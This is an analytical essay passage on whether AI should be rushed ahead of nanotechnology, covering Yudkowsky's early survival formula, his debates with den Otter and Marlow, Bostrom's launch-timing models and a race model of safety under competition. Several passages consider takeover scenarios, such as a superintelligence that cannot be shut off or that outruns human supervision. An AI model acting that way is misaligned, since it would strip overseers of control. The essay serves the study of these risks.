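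Finally, the prospect of nanotechnology might set off an ordinary nuclear war. Yudkowsky thought humanity would probably survive that, perhaps in Australia, and face the same problem again ten to fifty years later. He suggested storing what people knew about AI somewhere safe, so that AI would have a better chance next time.

These ideas range from sensible to desperate, but each gives humanity some chance if nanotechnology arrives first. The waiting seed AI also seems inconsistent with what he wrote a year later. In 2000, his best hope was that someone could build an AI by brute force on a nanocomputer, but in 2001 that possibility was one of his main reasons for fearing nanocomputers.

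### Why he thought AI was the better risk to face first

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for an AI that would reliably help people, contains the fullest version of the case. Near the end, Yudkowsky compares AI with other dangerous technologies, starting with a warning about how people choose between risks. They may prefer a course with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk of extinction to one with a definite 20% risk, even though the first has about an 86% chance of killing everyone. He thought it tempted people because it let them imagine escaping the risk entirely.

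He believed AI was safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". His argument depended on how much success with one would help with the other. A Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology, but safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. Someone could accept this argument even if they thought AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky also imagined Friendly AIs of roughly human ability working in ordinary jobs, rather than a superintelligence that ran everything. One that worked in nanotechnology might design defences but refuse to design weapons, and enough of them would push research towards protective uses. This hope is more modest than the Sysop Mind, but it depends on nobody being able to get the weapons designed by human engineers or by an AI willing to design them.

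His more ambitious prediction was that a superhuman AI would quickly create nanotechnology itself. He thought it could do this once it had worked out how proteins fold, using laboratories that already made DNA and proteins to order. Building AI first would therefore bring nanotechnology sooner and put it in the hands of whoever or whatever controlled the AI.

Yudkowsky also argued that building an AI takes less cleverness as computers get faster. The first AI appears when the cleverness required falls to the level of the most capable research project, and he hoped its builders would also be the likeliest to understand Friendliness. If computers keep getting faster, less and less capable groups can build an AI, while making one Friendly remains as hard as ever. With enough computing power, someone might even create an AI by accident.

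Yudkowsky expected nanocomputers to have thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, at which point building an AI would take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom". He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after computers first made AI possible.

This part of the argument has held up better than the dates, but not in a way that supports the conclusion. Ordinary data centres have given developers enough computing power to train capable AI systems whose workings they only partly understand, so the kind of AI he feared can arrive before nanotechnology.

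Yudkowsky also had conflicting views about how many people should work on AI. His 2000 plan would have given the core of the design to everyone. By 2001 he thought that if computing power became extremely plentiful, humanity might get through with ten leading projects "but not a hundred", because one project cheating would be enough to prevent it. An open-source industry would have made a hundred projects more likely.

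To influence which technology came first, he recommended what he called selective support, which meant speeding up the technology you prefer instead of trying to ban the one you fear. He reasoned that a ban on nanotechnology or AI is useless until its supporters have enough political power to enforce it almost everywhere, and he thought they never would. Selective support does some good with the first supporter and more with each one after that. The Singularity Institute was already practicing it by running its own project and urging other researchers to adopt its ideas about Friendliness.

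But selective support only works if it goes to Friendly AI. Money and enthusiasm for Friendly AI can also attract people to the field who don't care whether AI is friendly, and better techniques for building minds are useful for both friendly and unfriendly AI. Faster chips would also make careless AI easier to build, but Yudkowsky argued against slowing them down relative to other technologies because they would help AI arrive before nanotechnology.

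### The survival formula

In his January 2001 reply to Marlow, Yudkowsky reduced the argument to a multiplication:

**chance of survival = chance that AI comes first × chance that Friendly AI is possible × chance that the first builders succeed in making theirs Friendly**

If each of the three chances were two in three, their product would be about 30%, the ceiling he had given in 1999. Raising any of them would raise the product, and hurrying was supposed to raise the first.

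In the formula, nanotechnology coming first always means extinction. As he put it, "If nanotech, we're screwed." But his own plan had listed several ways of surviving that outcome. If they are included, the chance of survival is *af* + (1 − *a*)*n*, where *a* is the chance that AI comes first, *f* is the chance that an AI built first turns out well, and *n* is the chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first.

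The case for rushing AI depends heavily on *n*, the chance of a good outcome if nanotechnology comes first. Suppose that without any hurry AI has a 30% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of turning out well. A crash programme doubles the chance of coming first to 60%, but gives the builders less time to be careful. If *n* is zero, the programme is worth it as long as the AI still has more than a 30% chance of turning out well. That threshold rises to 40% if *n* is 20%, and to 50% if *n* is 40%. Yudkowsky left *n* out, which has about the same effect as setting it to zero, the value that lets the builders be most careless.

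Yudkowsky did have an argument that *n* was small, even if the war was avoidable. People who survived nanotechnology would still have to survive AI. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of a good outcome if it comes first, and the world has a 50% chance of getting through nanotechnology. Then developing nanotechnology first is better only if the extra years raise AI's chance of a good outcome above 80%. He thought the extra years would lower it, because of the nanocomputers. His fifth premise therefore matters more than it seems to, since without it a critic could say that a later AI would be much safer.

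Even so, this argument is about which technology should come first, so it doesn't necessarily call for rushing AI. If nanotechnology is fifty years away, people who want AI first can still take thirty years to build it.

### Bostrom on the order of arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the case more cautiously in *Existential Risks* (2002), which surveyed the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He ranked the sudden ones roughly by likelihood, mainly to start a discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

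He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. With nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He thought superintelligence was worth getting early because people would have to face its dangers eventually, and because it would reduce other risks in the meantime. It could advise governments and speed up nanotechnology, shortening the period when dangerous replicators existed without adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

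Bostrom's argument didn't depend on nanotechnology always ending in war, but even a shorter danger period could leave time to build the weapons. Yudkowsky's timetable put the first shields against grey goo nine months after military replicators. If a superintelligence made all research ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about four weeks, but Gubrud thought a state with mature replicators could build its whole arsenal in a day. The speed-up would help only if the superintelligence worked on the defences first, or if somebody kept the weapons from being built until the defences were ready.

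Bostrom also allowed an exception. If it matters that the first superintelligence is an uploaded human, nanotechnology might be worth having first, because it would make uploading much easier.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he now separated two kinds of risk. A "state risk" builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A "step risk" comes with a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and ends when the transition is over. Hurrying reduces a state risk because it leaves less time for something to go wrong, but it doesn't do the same for a step risk, just as running across a minefield doesn't make the crossing safer.

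Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as a state risk that was about to become enormous, and AI as a step that someone had to take sooner or later. If that's right, waiting helps only if the step gets safer in the meantime.

The exception for uploading, which Bostrom by then called brain emulation, also became more conditional. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and less for those who worry about a second transition, since a world that had safely reached emulations might still have to face AI afterwards. The guide also reports that Bostrom thought people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in computer hardware. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2001, but he was more worried about falling behind nanotechnology.

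### How long it is worth waiting

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) published a simple model of how much extra risk from AI would be justified by building it sooner. The model starts from estimates made at a conference at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Advanced AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this, leaving 14 for everything else. The model spreads those 14 points evenly over 85 years, so each year sooner that AI arrives means one year less of exposure to the other risks.

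| AI arrives earlier by | Other risks fall by | Speeding up does harm if AI risk rises from 5% to more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 5.16% |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 5.82% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 6.65% |

On these numbers, a team that finished five years early would make humanity less safe if its haste added even one percentage point to the risk from AI.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a general rule, summarised in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), for when to launch a superintelligence. Humanity survives only if it lasts until the launch and the launch goes well. Waiting another year makes sense if it raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of lasting until the launch.

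To apply this rule to Yudkowsky's 1999 figures, suppose, generously to him, that his whole 70% chance of doom came from nanowar and was spread evenly over the sixteen years to 2015. The risk would then be a little over 7% a year. If a launch now had a 50% chance of going well, another year of preparation would have to raise that chance to about 54% to be worth the risk. With the Oxford participants' figures for the other dangers, raising it to 50.1% would be enough. Disagreement about how dangerous it is to wait is therefore enough on its own to turn a case for rushing into a case for taking care.

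Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a few per cent of AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even riskier gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the overall danger.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom starts from the interests of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is mostly ageing and disease, and about 170,000 people die each day from all causes. The argument has the same structure as the one from 1999, but it replaces nanowar with a danger that is familiar and certain.

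His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

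But this only compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that AI becomes safer over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. The longest delays come when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress gives little reason to wait. In many of the cases he tried, it was best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

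The 97% figure drew much criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in the paper "abhorrent". Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counted, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In a reply to other critics, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. He had also meant to work out the best timing for reducing extinction risk, but according to his note to the online version, he left that out for length, and it "might never get done".

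That missing calculation is the relevant one for Yudkowsky's argument, because he wanted to save the species. Ageing kills individuals but doesn't threaten humanity with extinction, so it is no reason to hurry if the goal is to save the species. Bostrom's earlier work, which the new paper cites, found that from this wider point of view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

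## Is rushing AI as dangerous as rushing nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky's critics on the Extropians list thought he was risking a larger danger to avoid a smaller one. In July 1999 den Otter wrote that building a superintelligence and hoping it would be kind was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to slow things down.

### Whether people could run or hide

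Two days later den Otter explained why he feared AI more than nanotechnology, a contrast he had described in March as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that any nanotechnology good enough to destroy the world could also take people into space, where they could live until they were ready to become superintelligent themselves. They could run from replicators, hide from them, or perhaps fight them and win. They could do none of this against a superhuman AI, which would outthink them at every step, so there would be little or no room for error.

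Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter that superhuman intelligence was the ultimate weapon, and called it "an inescapable one". But he denied that anyone could act on the point. Den Otter wanted to hold AI back for about twenty years so that a group of people could upload themselves first. Yudkowsky compared this to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He argued that stopping his work on AI would also stop his work on enhancing human intelligence, which den Otter wanted, and that the delay would raise the chance of something else destroying the planet.

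Yudkowsky also put his "extremely pessimistic" chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, and his "extremely optimistic" chance that den Otter would be among the first few people to upload at 1%, so he considered AI ten times the better bet. In response, den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would climb into a machine that had a 90% chance of killing him and a 10% chance of giving him bliss. He thought a rational person would look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter hadn't offered him better odds.

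That is a fair reply to den Otter's plan, but the 1% was the chance that one man would get what he wanted, not the chance that humanity would survive a delay. Den Otter put the chance of surviving a delay at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for the people who uploaded. Neither man gave much reason for his numbers.

### Marlow's objection

Marlow ranked nanotechnology as the bigger risk but thought its benefits justified it, whereas he thought an AI smarter than people offered "only certain disaster".

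When Yudkowsky pressed him, Marlow listed three worries. The people who programmed the AI, or soldiers who tampered with it, might give it human faults. It might malfunction and be impossible to shut off. Or it might be so alien that nobody could know why it did anything, and it could as easily help people build an everlasting utopia as exterminate them all tomorrow. The last worry undercuts his claim that disaster is certain, because nobody can be sure that an unpredictable AI will do harm. His argument is stronger as an objection to living under a threat that nobody can measure.

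Marlow had also said that it didn't seem very bright to create something smarter than people and hand it all the weapons. Yudkowsky thought it brighter than handing them to a human, because "We *know* what humans do with weapons." He argued that power would not make an AI less trustworthy, since power corrupts humans only because they evolved to win power struggles. Marlow answered that he had never claimed it would. He meant that a more powerful AI could do more harm if it went wrong, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address.

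Marlow also saw a drawback in Yudkowsky's hope that a Friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology, because an AI in charge of developing it would have the best and fastest means of getting rid of everyone.

Yudkowsky also told him that halting progress would not be enough to prevent AI, because the world's networked computers were already powerful enough to run one. People would have to push technology backwards and keep it there forever. If Yudkowsky was right about the computers, this is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against taking an extra ten or twenty years.

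### Four things "dangerous" can mean

These exchanges make little progress partly because "dangerous" can refer to how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, whether people could recover from it, or how much hurrying adds to the risk. Only the last of these bears directly on whether to rush. The size of a danger, even an enormous one, is no reason to wait if it will be just as large in twenty years.

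Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely to end in catastrophe, because he gave a superintelligence an even chance of being benevolent but came to think that nanotechnology was bound to lead to war. den Otter thought a hostile AI far more likely than not, because he expected any rational mind to want total control and to see humans as microbes that might create a competitor. Nobody could test either view then. Today companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody is close to building an assembler. A catastrophe within the next twenty years is therefore surely more likely to come from AI, whichever technology would be riskier once it existed.

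In March 2000, when den Otter wanted to outlaw AI, Yudkowsky objected that the delay might last until a nanotechnology disaster struck. He called a disaster that killed most of the Earth's population a "partial loss" and one that killed all life in the Solar System a "total loss". A hostile superintelligence could presumably invent and use nanotechnology itself, so the worst case for AI is at least as bad as the worst case for nanotechnology. It would also be less likely than a nanotechnology disaster to leave survivors by accident. Even so, Bostrom considers it "far from certain" that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everybody.

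Den Otter's strongest argument is that people could recover from a partial loss, because the survivors could try again. But he made escape sound too easy, since on Yudkowsky's timetable the weapons would arrive before the spacecraft needed to get away.

Defence on Earth looks hard as well. Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller *Nano*, proposed filling the air, the oceans and the ground with tiny machines that would attack any rogue replicator from all sides. Each machine would constantly broadcast an all-clear signal, and a drop in the signal would trigger the counterattack. The swarm would have no central command, so that its healthy parts could attack any part that went wrong. He preferred this to Drexler's active shields because he thought those would first need an infallible nonhuman intelligence.

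Marlow admitted that nobody could build the swarm until nanotechnology worked, so the danger would be greatest at the start. He suggested putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion bomb rigged to go off if anything escaped. He also admitted that if most of the swarm went rogue, nobody could stop it. His defence against nanotechnology therefore leaves as little room for error as den Otter's superhuman AI.

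AI developers have no room for error once a system is superhuman and free to act, but they can make mistakes with weaker systems and correct them. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study it under controlled conditions. But tests may reassure people too easily. In one of his models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time.

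Rushing makes both technologies more dangerous. If nanotechnology is rushed, states may have weapons before they have defences or any way of checking on one another. Rushing AI gives its builders less time to learn what their system will try to do. The same carelessness would probably do more harm with AI, because people could survive a botched nanotechnology programme and learn from it.

In 1999 Yudkowsky and den Otter argued at length about how dangerous AI was, but neither thought much about whether rushing it would increase the danger. Yudkowsky treated the chance of a friendly superintelligence as "absolute", meaning that people couldn't do much to raise it. den Otter thought any superintelligence would discard kindness as a handicap, whatever its makers intended. If either was right, building the AI slowly and carefully would make little difference to how it behaved.

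### The two orders in numbers

Yudkowsky's survival formula becomes *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* when it is extended to include the chance of surviving nanotechnology. Here *p* is the chance that AI comes first, *a* is the chance that it then goes well, and *b* is the chance that, if nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both it and any AI built afterwards.

In this invented example, hurrying AI raises the chance that it arrives before nanotechnology from 40% to 70%, but lowers the chance that it goes well from 50% to 30%.

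| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Chance AI comes first (*p*) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance AI goes well (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Survival if *b* = 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Survival if *b* = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Hurrying is barely the better policy if nanotechnology coming first always means extinction, and clearly the worse one if humanity has a 30% chance of surviving that order. The two policies are equal when *b*, the chance of surviving that order, is about 3%. That is roughly a one-in-ten chance of surviving nanotechnology followed by a one-in-three chance of surviving AI.

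On these figures, someone can justify rushing AI only if they are almost certain that developing nanotechnology first would be fatal. Yudkowsky's own plans for surviving it suggest that the chance of survival is more than 3%.

The other half of the dispute is how much hurrying lowers *a*. If *a* stayed at 50%, hurrying would raise survival from 20% to 35% when *b* is zero, and from 38% to 44% when *b* is 30%. It would be the better choice whenever *b* was below 50%. This is roughly how the choice looked to Yudkowsky in 1999, and it makes his impatience much easier to understand. But with *b* at 30%, hurrying stops being worthwhile if it lowers *a* by more than about nine percentage points, to below about 41%.

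### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Nanotechnology was not Yudkowsky's original reason for wanting to build AI quickly. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls growing up on the side of scientists and engineers against the people who wanted to regulate them. In 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against and talk of unassailable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk.

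He thinks this should have made him rethink everything. Instead he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason". His existing plan explains why he didn't test the argument very hard, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. In another essay in the series, he describes his earlier belief that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality" with it, which made speed look harmless.

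He dates the change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing what they would really have done. He realised he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code. This was embarrassing, because people in the field respected projects with programmers at work and had little respect for someone still trying to understand the problem. By then he had spent more than a year writing about Friendly AI, but he says he had not really believed he could fail.

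The essay also rejects his earlier argument that if careful builders delay to work on safety, careless ones will get there first. He came to think that AI researchers found losing to a rival much easier to imagine than making a mistake that killed six billion people. Even the best project available would not save anyone if its builders didn't know enough. He compared the clever arguments for going ahead to arguments for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine.

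He was no less afraid of nanotechnology than before, but he had become far more pessimistic about *a*, which he now thought depended on what the builders understood. Arguing about who comes first doesn't help if every available builder would fail.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI. In a supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says he was an accelerationist before he recognised that making AI safe takes separate work. He and Soares still think it would be a tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to do the job properly.

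According to Bostrom, they suggest that a team of genetically enhanced geniuses might eventually help the world through the transition. In 1999 den Otter also proposed making people smarter first, with whatever technology was available, and Yudkowsky answered "*Laugh*". The two plans differ considerably, as den Otter wanted to be one of the people upgraded. But Yudkowsky now accepts much of what den Otter told him about delay.

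### The case for speed in 2026

The best current argument for speed doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

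Besides ageing, Bostrom considers the risk of extinction from other technologies, which he expects to grow. He thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Yudkowsky had the same hope, but for a shorter list of threats. Some of the threats on Bostrom's list come from AI itself. He notes that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the means to make such weapons, or raise the stakes between states enough to start a war. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected nanowar whether or not anyone built AI. A danger that AI development creates is a poor reason to hurry it, unless the development will happen anyway.

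The cost of delay depends heavily on which danger people are trying to outrun. Bostrom's basic model gives this formula for the wait that maximises life expectancy:

**best wait in years = (1/*r*) × ln[*R*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

Here *R* is the risk of launching AI today and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5% before a successful launch (*m*₀) and about 0.07% after it (*m*₁).

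The same formula gives the wait that maximizes the species' chance of survival if we set *m*₀ to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *m*₁ to zero. The first row of the table uses the yearly risk of nanowar implied by Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, and the last row uses the figures from GiveWell's model.

| Danger while waiting | Yearly chance | Best wait if AI risk starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 20% |
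|---|---|---|---|
| Nanowar, as feared in 1999 | about 7% | under 2 years | none |
| Individual death, mostly from ageing and disease | 2.5% | about 9 years | about 8 months |
| Extinction from causes other than AI | about 0.16% | about 33 years | about 24 years |

People can therefore agree completely about the risk from AI but differ by decades on when to launch it, depending on whether they care more about people now alive or about the survival of the species. Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that the interests of existing people might be one component of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament. The right wait would then lie between those in the second and third rows, but nobody has agreed on how much weight each party should have.

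The formula assumes steady progress on safety. Bostrom bases his advice to develop the capability quickly and then pause ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") on a more detailed version, in which safety progress speeds up once a system capable of general human-level work exists. Progress is then very fast for weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and slower after that.

This is the best case for going faster now, because it saves time for the stage when time is most useful. But it depends on somebody being able to stop when that stage arrives. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the front runner uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Unless rivals agree to stop as well, the careful stage could be much shorter than is optimal in his models.

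Bostrom has practical reasons to distrust pausing earlier. If a pause comes too soon and nothing bad happens, people may refuse another when it matters. If researchers keep improving hardware and algorithms during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends. He also worries that a pause might exempt military work, moving development to places with less public oversight. These are objections to particular ways of slowing down, and he doesn't claim that they justify a policy of rushing.

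Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument from ageing that superintelligence would kill the same sick and dying people it was supposed to save. They would rather speed up medical research, use narrow AI tools for it, and preserve the brains of those who die in the meantime. Brain preservation is also a gamble, since nobody has revived a preserved brain. But Bostrom's model partly supports their position, because it implies that superintelligence should never be launched if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how high that risk is and how much safety work would reduce it.

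Häggström objects that Bostrom never asks whether people consent to the gamble. Consent wouldn't change the odds of survival, but it affects who may decide that they are good enough. Häggström thinks builders should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of apocalypse by 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has the same complaint about *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay in which Dario Amodei describes many ways AI could go wrong, still insists on pushing ahead, and ends with "We have no time to lose." Amodei has since called on the industry to pace itself.

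### What the absence of nanowar shows

The nanowar that Yudkowsky expected by 2015 did not happen, but this is almost no evidence about how dangerous nanotechnology would be, because he predicted a war after someone built assemblers, and nobody has built one. So the value of *b* is as uncertain as it was in 1999.

The absence of a war is some evidence about *p*. If nanotechnology was never going to arrive in time to compete with AI, then *p* was close to 1 even without hurrying. In the worked example, careful builders would then have had a 50% chance of success and hurried ones 30%, whatever *b* was. The crash programme would have lowered the chance of success by twenty percentage points with no benefit in return.

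Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast also affects how much to trust him on AI. Ben Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He finds the nanotechnology forecast especially relevant because it closely resembles the current one about AI. Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples selectively, and one commenter replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. Both points seem right. The failed forecast is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky when he is nearly certain of doom, but his arguments for fearing AI still need to be answered separately.

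The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* mocks a different weakness: when the stakes are large enough, almost any invented probability will justify a crash programme. It combines the old forecasts with an estimate of 10⁵² future lives and concludes that even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them would justify spending $3 quadrillion on Friendly AI. The author then asks for a million dollars a year. Such calculations can easily leave out the damage that the programme itself might do.

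Another reason nanotechnology hasn't come first may be that it depends on AI. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagines a future in which strong AI never works, and general assemblers never arrive either because they would have needed something like AI to succeed. If so, the race that worried Yudkowsky could never have taken place, and nanowar would be possible only after somebody had built the kind of AI that he hoped would prevent it.

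## How competition reduces safety: a model of the race

Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to hurry because he thought nanotechnology was coming. Competition can make them hurry even without that deadline, because a team that takes time to be careful may lose to one that doesn't.

In 2011, Carl Shulman, then at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Armstrong explained why this is hard to avoid. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everybody, but whoever built it first would get most of the benefit. Each competitor therefore gets the reward for its own speed but bears only a small share of the extra danger.

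They gave an example of how speed might reduce safety. A state could give its AI more computing power, so that it ran much faster or in many more copies. Research would accelerate, but people could no longer supervise the AI in any detail. They also expected the lead to go to whichever powers had the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, which would make a wise winner less likely.

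We have little historical evidence of how leaders would handle this. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their rough calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. We therefore can't infer from their decision to go ahead what a government would do if the risk were substantial.

### How much safety the front runner can afford

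Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the problem into a small mathematical model. Several teams are racing to build the first AI, and three quantities describe them:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety (*s*)** is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much it minds a rival succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

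Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the front runner is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the front runner chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Or it can undercut the front runner by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. Undercutting is the better choice if

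***s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.**

The front runner wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Front runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | none |

In the middle row, suppose the front runner were more careful and chose a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up would get 0.48 by letting the front runner win and almost 0.6 by undercutting it, so the runner-up would undercut. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

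In the top row, the runner-up takes no precautions. It still loses, so its own AI causes no harm. The runner-up does damage by forcing the front runner to take fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's affects the front runner's safety level. A bitter rival that is 0.2 behind will therefore hold the front runner to a safety level of 0.2, even if the front runner is benevolent towards it.

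A benevolent front runner might do better to drop out. With only two teams, the remaining one would have no reason to take risks and could choose complete safety. The team that left would score 1 minus its enmity, which is more than 0.2 unless it minds its rival's success at least 80% as much as it minds a disaster. This works only if the rival believes that the front runner has stopped, and if nobody else is close behind.

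### What happens with more teams

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). If enmity is also 1, the front runner's safety equals the gap, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

The general formula in the paper gives the same answers. When µ is no larger than *e*, it is

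**average chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).**

A larger µ means that winning depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety. With two bitter rivals, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. When µ is close to zero, skill makes almost no difference to who wins, and every team abandons precautions. µ depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can change it much, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains little.

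They have more hope of reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They would also encourage teams to merge. By their formulas, halving the enmity between five bitter rivals cuts the average risk from 83% to 67%, about as much as merging them into two teams would. But rivals who hate each other are unlikely to merge, so in practice the two remedies probably go together.

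### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas with µ set to 1.

| Average chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
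|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each knows its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everything | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

If two bitter rivals know neither their own capability nor each other's, each has an even chance of winning, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety a little further would make a rival only slightly more likely to win, and it would make that rival's AI more dangerous if it did win.

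Once capabilities are public, a team that is barely ahead knows that its rival could win by cutting safety slightly, so it has to drop its own precautions almost to nothing. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but the average lead is only 1/3. Average safety therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

In the model, the race is always safest when the teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But more information doesn't always add risk. When enmity is 0.5, the teams are safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own, because a weak team that can't see the others may cut corners in the hope that they are weak too. Adding teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

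Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams had little idea of their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. This is much less true now that the leading companies can compare their models on public tests, though they may still know little about what their rivals have built but not yet released.

### What the model leaves out

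Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what the others do. No team can wait, stop or catch up. Luck plays no part in who wins, although Shulman and Armstrong's earlier model included random variation in development times. Every precaution slows a team down, though in practice some safety work also improves the product. All the teams agree about the risk, so none wins by being overconfident.

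The teams also count only their own losses. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than its rival's success. A company facing bankruptcy might see it roughly that way, but it would be absurd for the rest of the world to do so. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out teams that would rather have a disaster than see their rival win, because they stop at an enmity of 1.

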